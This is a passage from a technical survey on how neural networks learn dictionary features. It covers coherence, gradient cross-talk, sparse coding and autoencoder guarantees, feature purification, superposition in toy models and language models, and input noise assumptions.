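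The objection is therefore right about parity in the dictionary setting. Replacing the structured inputs with uniform ones removes a clue to the hidden subset that was available without labels, so the comparison cannot show that structure in general makes features learnable. But it would be wrong to conclude that structure always contains such a clue. Giving all bits the same bias reveals nothing about the subset, yet it makes short parities learnable because the label then correlates with single bits. A moderate spike in the covariance, by contrast, helps only if it overlaps with the target, and a large one in the wrong direction makes the target harder to find. Whether natural data have helpful structure is an empirical question. It is plausible when the same causes produce both the main variation in the inputs and the labels, as cell type does for gene activity, and much less so when the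 label depends on a small detail.

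## Incoherence: how nearly orthogonal the patterns must be

In the images of lines and rectangles described earlier, all ten patterns were perpendicular to one another. Real patterns often overlap. A square outline contains four line segments, and if one scales the outline and one of its sides to length 1, their inner product is 0.5. The usual measure of overlap is coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length patterns:

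$$c=\max_{i\neq j}|M_i\cdot M_j|.$$

The coherence $c$ of a dictionary is 0 if all its patterns are perpendicular and 1 if two of them are equal up to sign. Theorists compare $c$ with $1/\sqrt d$, the typical overlap of two random directions in $d$ dimensions, and call a dictionary $\mu$-incoherent if $c\leq\mu/\sqrt d$.

### What incoherence does not imply

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the patterns of an incoherent dictionary as nearly orthogonal. This is true of each pair of patterns but not of the dictionary as a whole. At most 500 vectors in 500 dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but 1,000 random unit vectors in the same space typically have a coherence of only about 0.21, so every pair is within about 12 degrees of a right angle. At least 500 of these vectors are still linear combinations of the others.

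Coherence is also unrelated to how often patterns occur together. The three rectangles in the clustered images were perpendicular but tended to appear together. Conversely, if two separate coin tosses decide whether an image contains a square outline and whether it contains one of the square's sides, the two patterns are statistically independent but overlap by 0.5.

Low coherence does not imply uncorrelated input coordinates (pixels), or the reverse. The patterns $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ are perpendicular, but the two pixels are correlated if the first pattern's coefficient varies more than the second's. Conversely, suppose the patterns are three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with independent coefficients of equal variance. The two pixels are then uncorrelated and have equal variance, but the coherence is 0.5. One therefore cannot detect this kind of overlap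 from the covariance of the inputs.

### Cross-talk in the gradient

For a two-layer network on dictionary inputs, Shi and colleagues write the first update of a neuron's weights as a multiple of $\sum_j T_jM_j$, plus a term for any noise in the inputs. Here $T_j$ is the average of the label times the coefficient of pattern $j$, over inputs that activate the neuron. The component of this update along pattern $\ell$ is

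$$M_\ell\cdot\sum_j T_jM_j \;=\; T_\ell+\sum_{j\neq\ell}T_j\,(M_\ell\cdot M_j).$$

The second term is cross-talk. Each neighbour contributes in proportion to its inner product with pattern $\ell$.

In the clustered images, $T_j$ was $\tfrac14$ for the three rectangles and zero for the lines. Suppose the rectangles are perpendicular to one another but one line has an inner product of 0.3 with each of them. The update's component along this line is then $3\times0.3\times\tfrac14=0.225$, almost as large as the 0.25 along each rectangle, although the line doesn't affect the label. If the neuron's weights become $w=M_1+M_2+M_3$, then $w\cdot x$ is the number of rectangles, plus 0.9 if the line is present. The line therefore changes $w\cdot x$ almost as much as an extra rectangle would, which is a serious problem when the label depends on whether the number of rectangles is odd.

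In this calculation, only overlap between relevant and background patterns does harm, but coherence is the maximum overlap over all pairs. Two lines could be identical, giving a coherence of 1, without affecting the update, because $T_j$ is zero for both. If the rectangles overlap one another by 0.3 and none overlaps a line, the component along each rectangle rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and $w\cdot x$ remains proportional to the number of rectangles. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports a related effect inside trained networks, where interference between correlated features with overlapping directions can be constructive.

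The optimiser affects cross-talk too. If the patterns are linearly independent, preconditioning can remove it. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the pattern coefficients $\phi$, and $T$ the vector of the values $T_j$. The covariance of noiseless inputs is $MCM^{\top}$. Multiplying the update $MT$ by the inverse of this matrix (or its pseudo-inverse if $D<d$) gives weights for which

$$w\cdot x=\phi^{\top}C^{-1}T.$$

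The inner products between patterns no longer appear. In the clustered images, $C^{-1}T$ has the same value for all three rectangles and is zero for the lines, so the neuron counts rectangles exactly. The drawback is that the inverse covariance amplifies any noise in the direction that separates two nearly parallel patterns, because the inputs vary little in that direction.

### A condition that excludes overcomplete dictionaries

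Shi and colleagues extend their learning theorem from orthonormal dictionaries to incoherent ones, provided that $\mu\leq O(\sqrt d/D)$, so the coherence can be at most a constant divided by the number of patterns $D$. The $1/D$ comes from a worst-case estimate. To bound a neuron's output, the proof expands $w\cdot x$ into inner products between patterns in the weights and patterns in the input, then replaces every inner product between different patterns with its largest permitted value. The number of terms grows with $D$, so the permitted value has to shrink as $D$ grows.

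The lemmas about the starting weights and the second gradient step use $D\mu/\sqrt d\leq1/16$, which means $c\leq1/(16D)$. The matrix $M^{\top}M$ then has ones on its diagonal, and the other entries in each row add up to less than $1/16$ in absolute value. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, every eigenvalue lies within $1/16$ of 1. Shi and colleagues use this for the upper bound of $17/16$, but it also gives a lower bound of $15/16$. No eigenvalue is therefore zero, so the patterns are linearly independent and $D\leq d$. This means Shi and colleagues' own theorem doesn't apply to any overcomplete dictionary, which is one with more patterns than dimensions.

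A better constant would barely change this. Suppose that the proof worked for $c\leq K/D$ with some larger $K$. Since $M^{\top}M$ has trace $D$ and rank at most $d$, the sum of its squared entries is at least $D^2/d$, which implies

$$c^2\;\geq\;\frac{D-d}{d\,(D-1)}.$$

Together, the two inequalities give $D-d<K^2$. Even with $K=10$, a dictionary in a million dimensions could have fewer than 100 patterns more than dimensions.

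The condition also excludes most dictionaries with fewer patterns than dimensions. For $D=100$ and $d=500$, it allows a coherence of at most about 0.0006. A hundred random unit vectors in 500 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.17, roughly 270 times the limit, and would need about 35 million dimensions to meet it. The extension therefore applies only when the whole dictionary is close to orthonormal, a much stronger requirement than having each pair nearly orthogonal.

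The condition is sufficient for the proof, but networks may learn without it. Suppose that five of the 100 random patterns are relevant and have the same value of $T_j$, while $T_j$ is zero for the 95 background patterns. The update's component along a background pattern is then typically about a tenth of its component along a relevant one, and the largest is about a quarter, so the first step would still favour the relevant patterns.

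Using the resulting direction is harder. If the weights are the sum of the five relevant patterns and each background pattern is present half the time, interference from the background has a standard deviation of 0.49. Subtracting the average interference from $w\cdot x$ and rounding to the nearest whole number would then miscount the relevant patterns in about 30% of images. If each background pattern is present only 5% of the time, the standard deviation falls to 0.21 and the error rate to about 2%. The dictionary is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from sparsity.

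### What sparsity buys

Consider a neuron whose weights equal one pattern $M_i$, and let $s$ be the number of patterns present in an input, all with coefficient 1. If pattern $i$ is absent, the neuron's input is at most $sc$. If it is present, the neuron's input is at least $1-(s-1)c$. A threshold therefore separates the two cases for every possible combination of patterns if

$$(2s-1)\,c<1.$$

The condition for correct detection does not include the size of the dictionary, because absent patterns cause no cross-talk. With a coherence of 0.17, the condition guarantees correct detection for up to three patterns at a time. In a dictionary of $2d$ patterns in $d$ dimensions, the coherence is at least about $0.7/\sqrt d$, so the guarantee can cover at most about $0.7\sqrt d$ patterns per input.

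The worst-case bound assumes that all overlaps add up with the same sign. In a random dictionary they mostly cancel, and the interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{s/d}$. The interference stays below 1/2 for all $D$ neurons at once if $s$ is at most about $d/(8\ln D)$, which is 13 for 100 patterns in 500 dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) also proves that a ReLU layer identifies the active features even when their expected number is of order $d/\log D$, provided that the sets of active features are random and the dictionary has low coherence and spreads nearly evenly over all directions. The network already contains the dictionary, so the result is about detecting patterns, not learning them.

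*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) proves that simple updates can learn an overcomplete dictionary from unlabelled inputs. The algorithms alternate between two steps. The first uses the current estimate of the dictionary to work out which patterns each input contains. The second adjusts that estimate to reduce the error in reconstructing the inputs. If the true coefficients were known, the second step would be gradient descent on a convex function. The proof shows that the updates still point approximately towards the true patterns when the coefficients are estimated.

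The guarantee holds for $D$ equal to any fixed multiple of $d$, provided that the coefficients of present patterns average zero, at most about $\sqrt d/(\mu\log d)$ patterns are present in one input, and every estimated pattern starts within about $1/\log d$ of a true one. The error then shrinks by a constant factor at each step, down to about $\sqrt{s/d}$ for the simplest version and to a negligible level for a more careful one. Arora and colleagues give a separate procedure for finding a suitable starting point.

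Coherence can thus be of order $1/\sqrt d$ here, compared with $1/D$ in the theorem of Shi and colleagues. But the guarantee is asymptotic. With the hidden constants set to 1, it requires that each input contain no more than about one pattern for a random dictionary in 500 dimensions, and about ten for a random dictionary of a million patterns in a million dimensions. Arora and colleagues note that this sparsity limit is within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical limit for incoherent dictionaries, and that alternating methods do not seem to work much beyond it in practice either.

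Other algorithms depend less on coherence. According to Arora and colleagues, a 2012 algorithm by Spielman and colleagues recovers any linearly independent dictionary from inputs with up to roughly $\sqrt d$ patterns each. Every dictionary that satisfies the condition of Shi and colleagues is linearly independent, but linearly independent patterns can also overlap heavily. The gradient analysis therefore requires near-orthogonality, while another algorithm could find the patterns without it if the inputs are sparse in the way Spielman and colleagues assume. For overcomplete dictionaries, *Iterative Atom Refinement* (2026) credits Novikov and White with a method that works when the number of patterns per input grows almost linearly with $d$. The method estimates the subspaces spanned by groups of patterns and intersects them, which is quite unlike ordinary network training.

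### Autoencoders and the starting point

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. When its encoder and decoder share the weights $W$, it computes hidden activations $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx-\varepsilon)$ and the output $W^{\top}r$. If each row of $W$ equals a pattern, the hidden neurons can indicate which patterns are present in the input.

*Sparse coding and autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) proves that this also works when the rows are only close to the patterns. If the coefficients are non-negative with mean $m_1$ and each row is within a distance $\delta$ of its pattern, the average cross-talk is at most $m_1s(\delta+c)$. Setting the bias $\varepsilon$ to twice this bound silences the neurons of absent patterns with high probability, while those of present patterns remain active.

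Rangamani and colleagues also show that the expected gradient nearly vanishes throughout a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary. For each neuron, the gradient consists mainly of two terms of order $s/D$, one along the neuron's current weights and one along the true pattern, which almost cancel. A small gradient does not prove that training would reach this neighbourhood, or that the true dictionary is a minimum. Simulations suggested that it is a local minimum, but they tested only very sparse inputs. Their settings, with 100 dimensions and up to 4,096 patterns, work out to one or two patterns per input.

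Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, prove that gradient descent converges to a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary, given unlimited data and a good starting point. The coherence allowed by their analysis of the hidden layer depends on the coefficients and the activation function. If the coefficients average zero, a layer that sets small activations to zero can identify the patterns and their signs with a coherence of up to $1/\log^2d$ and up to $d/\log d$ patterns per input. For non-negative coefficients and ReLU, the coherence must be below $\delta/s$, where $s$ is the number of patterns per input, and $s$ can be at most of order $1/\delta^2$. They call this limit on $s$ restrictive and suggest that it may come from their analysis.

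A more serious restriction is that the weights must start close to the true patterns, so these guarantees explain how a network can refine patterns it has almost found, but not how it finds them. Ignoring constants, a starting distance of $1/\log d$ in 500 dimensions corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the true pattern, whereas a random weight vector typically has a similarity of about 0.04. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) left open whether gradient descent from random weights can reach the neighbourhood of the dictionary. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (2026) still discusses an initialization barrier for optimisation-based methods.

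### Mixed features from perpendicular patterns

Labels can help a network to find patterns from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse a two-layer ReLU network on inputs with $D=d$ perpendicular patterns, of which a small number are present at a time. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^*_jz_j$, where $z_j$ is the coefficient of pattern $j$ and all the $w^*_j$ are of similar size. Early in training, a neuron that happens to start slightly better aligned with one pattern than with the others grows towards that pattern. The final weights of many neurons are approximately, up to scale,

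$$w\approx M_j+\Theta\!\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\neq j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}.$$

Each of these neurons has learned one pattern almost perfectly, along with a small amount of every other pattern, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. Every pattern affects the label, so $T_j$ in the earlier formula for the update is nonzero for every $j$, and each gradient step adds a little of the direction $\sum_jw^*_jM_j$. Overlap cannot be the cause, since the patterns are perpendicular and the cross-talk is therefore zero. Allen-Zhu and Li chose an orthogonal dictionary partly to make this clear. In the model of Shi and colleagues, background patterns are independent of the label, so this mechanism does not mix them in.

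The mixture hardly affects predictions on ordinary inputs, because these inputs are sparse and each contains only a few of the mixture's patterns. A perturbation that contains a little of every pattern has a much larger effect. For $d=10{,}000$ and $s=d^{0.36}\approx28$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the mixture changes a neuron's input by about 0.003 per unit length of an ordinary input and about 0.28 per unit length of such a perturbation.

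Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the trained network classifies almost all ordinary inputs correctly, but that a small perturbation along $\sum_jw^*_jM_j$ makes almost all of its predictions wrong. More data or longer training does not prevent this. The same perturbation works on networks trained from different random weights, since it depends only on the dictionary and the labelling rule.

Adversarial training, which continues training on inputs altered slightly to increase the error, removes most of this weakness. In the theorem, it makes the network correct on almost all inputs even under the worst perturbation of a given size, while the hidden weights change by only a vanishing fraction of their length. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification, because training mainly removes the mixtures and keeps the patterns the neurons already learned. They also prove that the network's neural tangent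 kernel, a fixed-feature method, cannot achieve comparable robustness to perturbations that change every coordinate slightly.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with part of this account. After ordinary training, a ResNet-34 image classifier had an accuracy above 80% on unaltered images and 0% on adversarial ones. With adversarially trained weights, accuracy was above 65% on unaltered images and above 42% on adversarial ones. The theorem does not explain the apparent loss on unaltered images, since purification reduces accuracy very little in its setting. The sparse dictionary model also has some support, because images could be reconstructed by combining about 4% or less of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet, an older image classifier.

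The proof simplifies training by fixing the output weights and raising the biases on a preset schedule. The theorems assume perpendicular patterns, though Allen-Zhu and Li state that the results extend easily to incoherent dictionaries. They also point out that gradient descent does not always produce fragile features, because ordinary training already achieves the best possible robustness when the labels come from a linear classifier on inputs that resemble a well-conditioned mixture of Gaussians.

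## Sparsity when there are more features than dimensions

With an incoherent dictionary, a layer can detect more patterns than it has dimensions. But coherence does not determine which patterns a network will represent when training can choose their directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this choice with a small network that compresses $n$ features into $m<n$ dimensions and then tries to restore them:

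$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Each input coordinate $x_i$ is the value of one feature. With probability $p$ the feature is active and its value is uniform between 0 and 1. Otherwise the value is zero, so a small $p$ means sparse features. Training minimises the average of $\sum_i I_i(x_i-y_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ weights the error on feature $i$. The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden layer, and its length is close to zero if the network drops the feature.

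Before the ReLU, output $i$ is

$$\|W_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i.$$

The sum is interference from the other features. If the network represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Without the ReLU, superposition never lowers the loss, and the best network keeps only the $m$ most important features.

### Two features in one dimension

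A short calculation with two equally important features and one hidden dimension shows what the ReLU changes. One solution is $W=(1,0)$ with biases $0$ and $p/2$. The network then copies the first feature exactly and always outputs the mean of the second, so the loss is the second feature's variance, $p/3-p^2/4$.

The other solution gives the features opposite directions, $W=(1,-1)$, with zero biases. The outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact, because the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. If both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is $1/6$, so the loss summed over both outputs is $p^2/3$.

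Sharing therefore wins when

$$\frac{p^2}{3}<\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4},\qquad\text{that is, when } p<\frac47.$$

At $p=0.05$, the loss is 0.0008 if the two features share a dimension and 0.016 if only one is kept. Sharing gives a lower loss because it causes errors only when both features are active, while dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I\leq1$, sharing gives the lower loss when $p$ is below $4I/(2+5I)$. For a second feature that is a tenth as important as the first, this threshold is 0.16.

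This comparison does not tune the scale or the biases of either solution. Tuning would improve only the second, because the first already outputs the mean for the dropped feature, which *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows is the best constant output. With $W=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and both biases equal to $p/2$, the second solution's outputs before the ReLU are $(x_1-x_2+p)/2$ and $(x_2-x_1+p)/2$. Their expected squared errors add up to $p/3-p^2/4$, the same error as keeping one feature. The ReLU then reduces the error further by replacing any negative output with zero, which is closer to the true value. A tuned pair therefore has lower error than a dedicated dimension for every $p$ below 1, and the crossover at 4/7 applies only to the two untuned solutions.

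But this advantage is tiny near $p=1$, and the network recovers only about half of each feature's variance, so a lower loss is not enough to show that a network represents both features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) counts overlapping features as superposed only if a decoder can restore each one to a stated accuracy. The untuned pair does well by that standard when inputs are sparse. At $p=0.05$, it leaves 2.6% of each feature's variance unexplained, whereas a linear decoder would leave at least half.

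### The phase diagrams of 2022

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying $p$ from 1 down to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. They trained ten networks for each setting and discarded the worst. The results formed three regions, in which the second feature was absent, shared the dimension with the first feature, or occupied it alone. The boundaries between the regions looked sharp.

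In larger networks, features gradually began to share dimensions as inputs became sparser. With 20 features in five dimensions, and each feature 30% less important than the one before, a network trained on dense inputs kept only the five most important features. As sparsity increased, overlap appeared first among the less important features and later reached the most important ones. At first, features shared dimensions in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When inputs are so sparse that usually at most one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference, so features that point away from each other add little error.

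For 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had:

$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes $j=i$, so a feature with its own dimension has $D_i=1$, and each member of an opposite pair has $D_i=1/2$. The measured values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 2/3 for triangles, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected these shapes were partly specific to the toy model.

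Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions, equal importance and three random starts per setting. With 40 features and $p=0.7$, 74% of features fell in the range he classifies as sharing, even though 0.7 is above 4/7. This agrees with the tuned calculation. However, the boundaries between his categories are rough, because his version of $D_i$ has $\|W_i\|^2$ in the numerator and so changes if all directions are lengthened equally. At $p=1$, his table gives each of the 40 features its own dimension, which is impossible in 20 dimensions.

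Bal's replication also showed that an undertrained network can look as if it were in superposition. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, each feature can have its own dimension, yet at $p=0.01$ about 82% of features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features take longer to learn because they receive few gradient updates.

### From partial to full representation

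The regular shapes come from problems with only a few features and a few dimensions. Guo and colleagues studied the same network with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features had the same statistics. As the width grew, more features gained directions of substantial length, until the network represented all 10,000. The network always represented more features than it had dimensions.

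The transition follows from the same trade-off as in the two-feature example. The cost of dropping a feature does not depend on the width. The interference from representing it grows with the average number of active features, $E$, and falls as the network becomes wider. Guo and colleagues estimate that the two costs balance at a critical width of order

$$m^*\sim E\,\log\frac nE.$$

Without the constant factor, the critical width is about 265 dimensions for the 10,000 features. Well below this width, the loss is proportional to $E$ and hardly depends on $m$. Well above it, the loss is proportional to $1/m$ and grows roughly as $E^2$. The derivation treats the interference as Gaussian noise, but its predictions closely matched the trained networks.

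One of Bal's observations fits this account. He trained a network with 160 features in 20 dimensions at $p=0.01$, found that every feature had a direction of substantial length, and left open whether this was a new regime. Converting his figures to the original definition gives $D_i\approx0.11$, close to the 0.125 each feature would have if all 160 shared the dimensions equally. With 1.6 active features on average, the formula gives a critical width of about 7, below the network's 20 dimensions, so full representation is expected.

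A network can represent a feature in this sense without making it easy to use. Shi, Li and colleagues report that a single linear map can recover every combination of $k$ active features only if the width grows almost as fast as $k^2$. Nonlinear decoders that search for a sparse solution need a width of only about $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. For 50 active features, $k^2$ is 2,500, far above the critical width of 265. A linear probe could therefore miss features that a nonlinear decoder would find.

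Feature frequencies also matter because some features in real data are much more common than others. When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies moderately uneven, the network represented common features first and gave them more space, so it had to be wider to represent every feature. At the same width and $E$, the loss was lower than with equal frequencies.

### What the optimiser can change

How many features a network represents depends on weight decay as well as on the data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the toy model on up to 10,240 features and varied the weight decay, a term in the optimiser that normally shrinks weights. With positive weight decay, the networks dropped most of the rarer features. With negative weight decay, which pulls every feature's vector towards length 1, they represented almost all features from the same data.

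The loss depended on width differently in networks that dropped features than in networks that represented all of them. In networks that dropped features, the loss was close to proportional to the total frequency of the missing features. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the ideal loss for a network of width $m$ falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For $\alpha=1.2$, doubling the width reduces it by only 13%. In networks that represented every feature, doubling the width roughly halved the loss for a broad range of frequency distributions, because the typical squared overlap between feature directions falls as $1/m$. When $\alpha$ was above about 1.5, the loss fell even faster.

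Those $1/m$ results are consistent with the transition that Guo and colleagues found. In their systematic tests, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 features with one active on average. If we ignore constants and uneven frequencies, the critical width for these settings is about 7, and their networks were all wider than that, with 10 to 100 dimensions.

### Correlated features

So far, features have been independent and interference has been pure noise. If two features always have equal values, interference between them helps. The weights $W=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ give both features the same direction and restore both exactly from one dimension, with half of each output coming from the feature itself and half from the other.

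Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlations between features affect how networks arrange them. Their networks tended to represent correlated features in perpendicular directions. When there wasn't enough room for that, the networks placed the features side by side, and with even less room, merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

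In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Mediano and colleagues tested this on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive text records from Wikipedia articles, and the same kind of network was trained to reconstruct this list from a narrow hidden layer. The learned directions for the twelve months formed a circle, because the names of neighbouring months often occur together. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.98, although none of their directions were perpendicular.

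The network reconstructs the word "Beatles" partly from the words that usually appear with it. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely restored it. In real passages its $R^2$ was above 0.5, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained it. When related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress most false positives.

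Both mechanisms operated in the same network. With 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others overlapped and needed a nonlinear decoder. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group.

Narrow layers and weight decay favour the helpful kind of overlap. Representing $n$ features with directions of length about 1 requires a total squared length of about $n$, whereas projecting the inputs onto their $m$ main directions of variation requires only $m$. For 10,000 words and a layer of 200 dimensions, the first requires about fifty times as much as the second. This also explains why weight decay had seemingly opposite effects in the two studies. To reduce the total squared length, a network has to drop features when they are independent, as in Liu and colleagues' study, but it can let correlated words share directions.

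Correlations between features also make separate training runs arrange those features more similarly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained linear networks with fewer hidden dimensions than classes to identify which class had the most evidence in the input. The evidence for different classes was independent, correlated in pairs, or correlated around a circle so that neighbouring classes often occurred together. For each condition, they compared the angles between class directions in 45 pairs of runs with different random starts. The angles varied widely between runs when the classes were independent, were partly consistent when classes were correlated in pairs, and were nearly identical when the correlations were circular.

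As a result, small input changes designed to fool one network also fooled the other in 5%, 33% and 98% of cases respectively. In the paired condition, correlated classes took perpendicular directions, whereas the directions for the months overlapped. Elhage and colleagues observed that networks give correlated features perpendicular directions while there is room and use other arrangements only when there isn't, which could explain the difference.

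Stevinson and colleagues found similar agreement in image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.99 across runs with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.80 with ten dimensions. They attribute this agreement to visual features shared by classes such as cats and dogs. The result is weaker evidence about input correlations because the researchers did not vary those correlations in the images.

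### From the toy model to language models

In the toy model, each input coordinate is already a feature, so training only has to assign each feature a direction. A network trained on pixels or text must first learn which patterns exist. The toy model is also trained to reproduce its whole input, so the experimenter's importance weights determine which features matter, a role normally played by labels. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

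Some superposition is unavoidable in the output layer of a language model. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments) but only 4,096 dimensions, so the token directions cannot all be perpendicular. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating tokens as the features. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as $1/m$. Excluding a part that does not depend on model size, the loss fell as $m^{-0.91\pm0.04}$, close to the toy model's prediction.

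Neither match shows that superposition is the cause. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so the first result would hold even if training had not arranged the directions. The second could have other explanations. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which loss falls as $1/m$ because adding neurons averages out their errors, although they argue that this model applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Larger language models are also usually deeper as well as wider, so attributing the exponent to width requires assuming that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate.

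Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, provides a more direct test. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka in which networks trained to imitate a language model hit a loss floor if their width was below a critical value that scaled as $E\log(n/E)$. This result supports the predicted limit on width, but it still depends on an estimate of how many features the language model has.

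The features inside language models are harder to check because nobody knows the true list. Finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things is not enough to show that a model has more features than dimensions, since rotating a set of perpendicular features also produces such neurons. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few learned directions at a time. Many of these directions have a clear interpretation. But Shi, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

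A sparse autoencoder can learn a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature. In a toy network with 22 known features, Bal trained a good sparse autoencoder that had a closely matching direction for every feature. For two features, though, the matching unit never activated when the feature was present. In a poorly trained autoencoder, this happened for 17 of the 22.

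## Gaussian noise added to the inputs

Photographs and measurements contain random variation that belongs to no pattern, and theorists usually model it as Gaussian noise. The word "Gaussian" is used in several ways in this literature. In the noisy dictionary model, an input is $M\phi+\zeta$, a sum of patterns $M\phi$ plus Gaussian noise $\zeta$. In a Gaussian mixture, an input is one of a few cluster centres plus noise, so it also combines structure with noise. In the single-index models discussed earlier, the whole input is Gaussian and has no underlying patterns.

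In the remaining use, Shi and colleagues add Gaussian noise inside the neurons, not to the data, during the first two gradient steps. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when the neuron's input $z$ crosses zero. Averaging over noise of standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$ replaces this jump with the smooth curve $\Phi(z/\sigma_\xi)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The smoothing makes the proof easier, and they switch it off for the rest of training.

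### Unlimited data

The general theorem of Shi and colleagues allows independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma_\zeta$ in each of the $d$ pixels. Their gradients are averages over the whole distribution, so there is no training set to memorise. With balanced classes, the noise contributes $\mathbb{E}[y\,\zeta\,\sigma'(w\cdot x+b)]$ to the first update. If it had no influence on whether the neuron fires, this term would be exactly zero, because the noise averages zero and is independent of the label. It does have some influence through $w\cdot\zeta$, but the starting weights are so small that the effect is negligible. (A network trained to reproduce its noisy inputs has no such cancellation, since the noise is part of its target.)

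The theorem nevertheless limits the noise:

$$\sigma_\zeta\leq O\!\left(\min\left\{\frac1{\tilde\sigma},\ \frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sqrt d}\right\}\right),\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=\sum_j\mathrm{Var}(\phi_j)+d\,\sigma_\zeta^2.$$

The total variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ includes the noise itself. If the hidden constants are 1, the limit $\tilde\sigma/\sqrt d$ therefore never has any effect, because $d\sigma_\zeta^2$ cannot exceed $\tilde\sigma^2$. The other limit becomes

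$$\sigma_\zeta^2\Big(\sum_j\mathrm{Var}(\phi_j)+d\,\sigma_\zeta^2\Big)\leq1.$$

For 100 patterns that each appear with probability 1/2, the pattern variances add up to 25. With $d=500$, the largest permitted $\sigma_\zeta$ is then about 0.16. The noise vector has a length of about 3.6, more than three times the length of a single pattern, but its component along any one pattern is typically only 0.16. If both constants are 1/2 instead, the two limits are about 0.09 and 0.13, and the same limit still sets the maximum.

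The permitted noise falls as the input dimension $d$ grows. With the same 100 patterns and $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, it is about 0.03. This is surprising, because most of the extra noise is perpendicular to every pattern and has no effect on a neuron whose weights are a sum of patterns. Shi and colleagues use the noise condition at the second gradient step to keep the network's output below 1 in absolute value on almost all inputs, so that every example has equal weight in the gradient of the hinge loss. The dependence on $d$ may therefore be an artifact of the proof.

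Noise also limits how well the finished network can count patterns. If a neuron's weights are the sum of $k$ perpendicular relevant patterns, the noise in its input has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\zeta\sqrt k$. For $k=5$ and $\sigma_\zeta=0.16$ this is 0.36, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong count in about 17% of images. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a large $k$. Its analysis of the first step requires background patterns to appear with probability at least of order $k^2/D$, which makes $\tilde\sigma$ at least of order $k$ and $\sigma_\zeta$ at most of order $1/k$. The noise in the count then shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$.

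Shi and colleagues give a mixture of two Gaussian clusters as a special case of their data model. But their theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the number of relevant patterns, $k$, to grow at least as fast as $\log^2 D$, and the mixture has only one.

### A fixed training set

With a finite number of examples, the noise no longer averages out completely, and a large network can use what is left to recognise individual training examples. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied when this happens. Each of their inputs consists of two patches of $d$ pixels. One patch, chosen at random, contains $y\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed signal vector and $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The other contains Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ per pixel and no component along $\mu$. The length of the noise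 is about $\sigma_p\sqrt d$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

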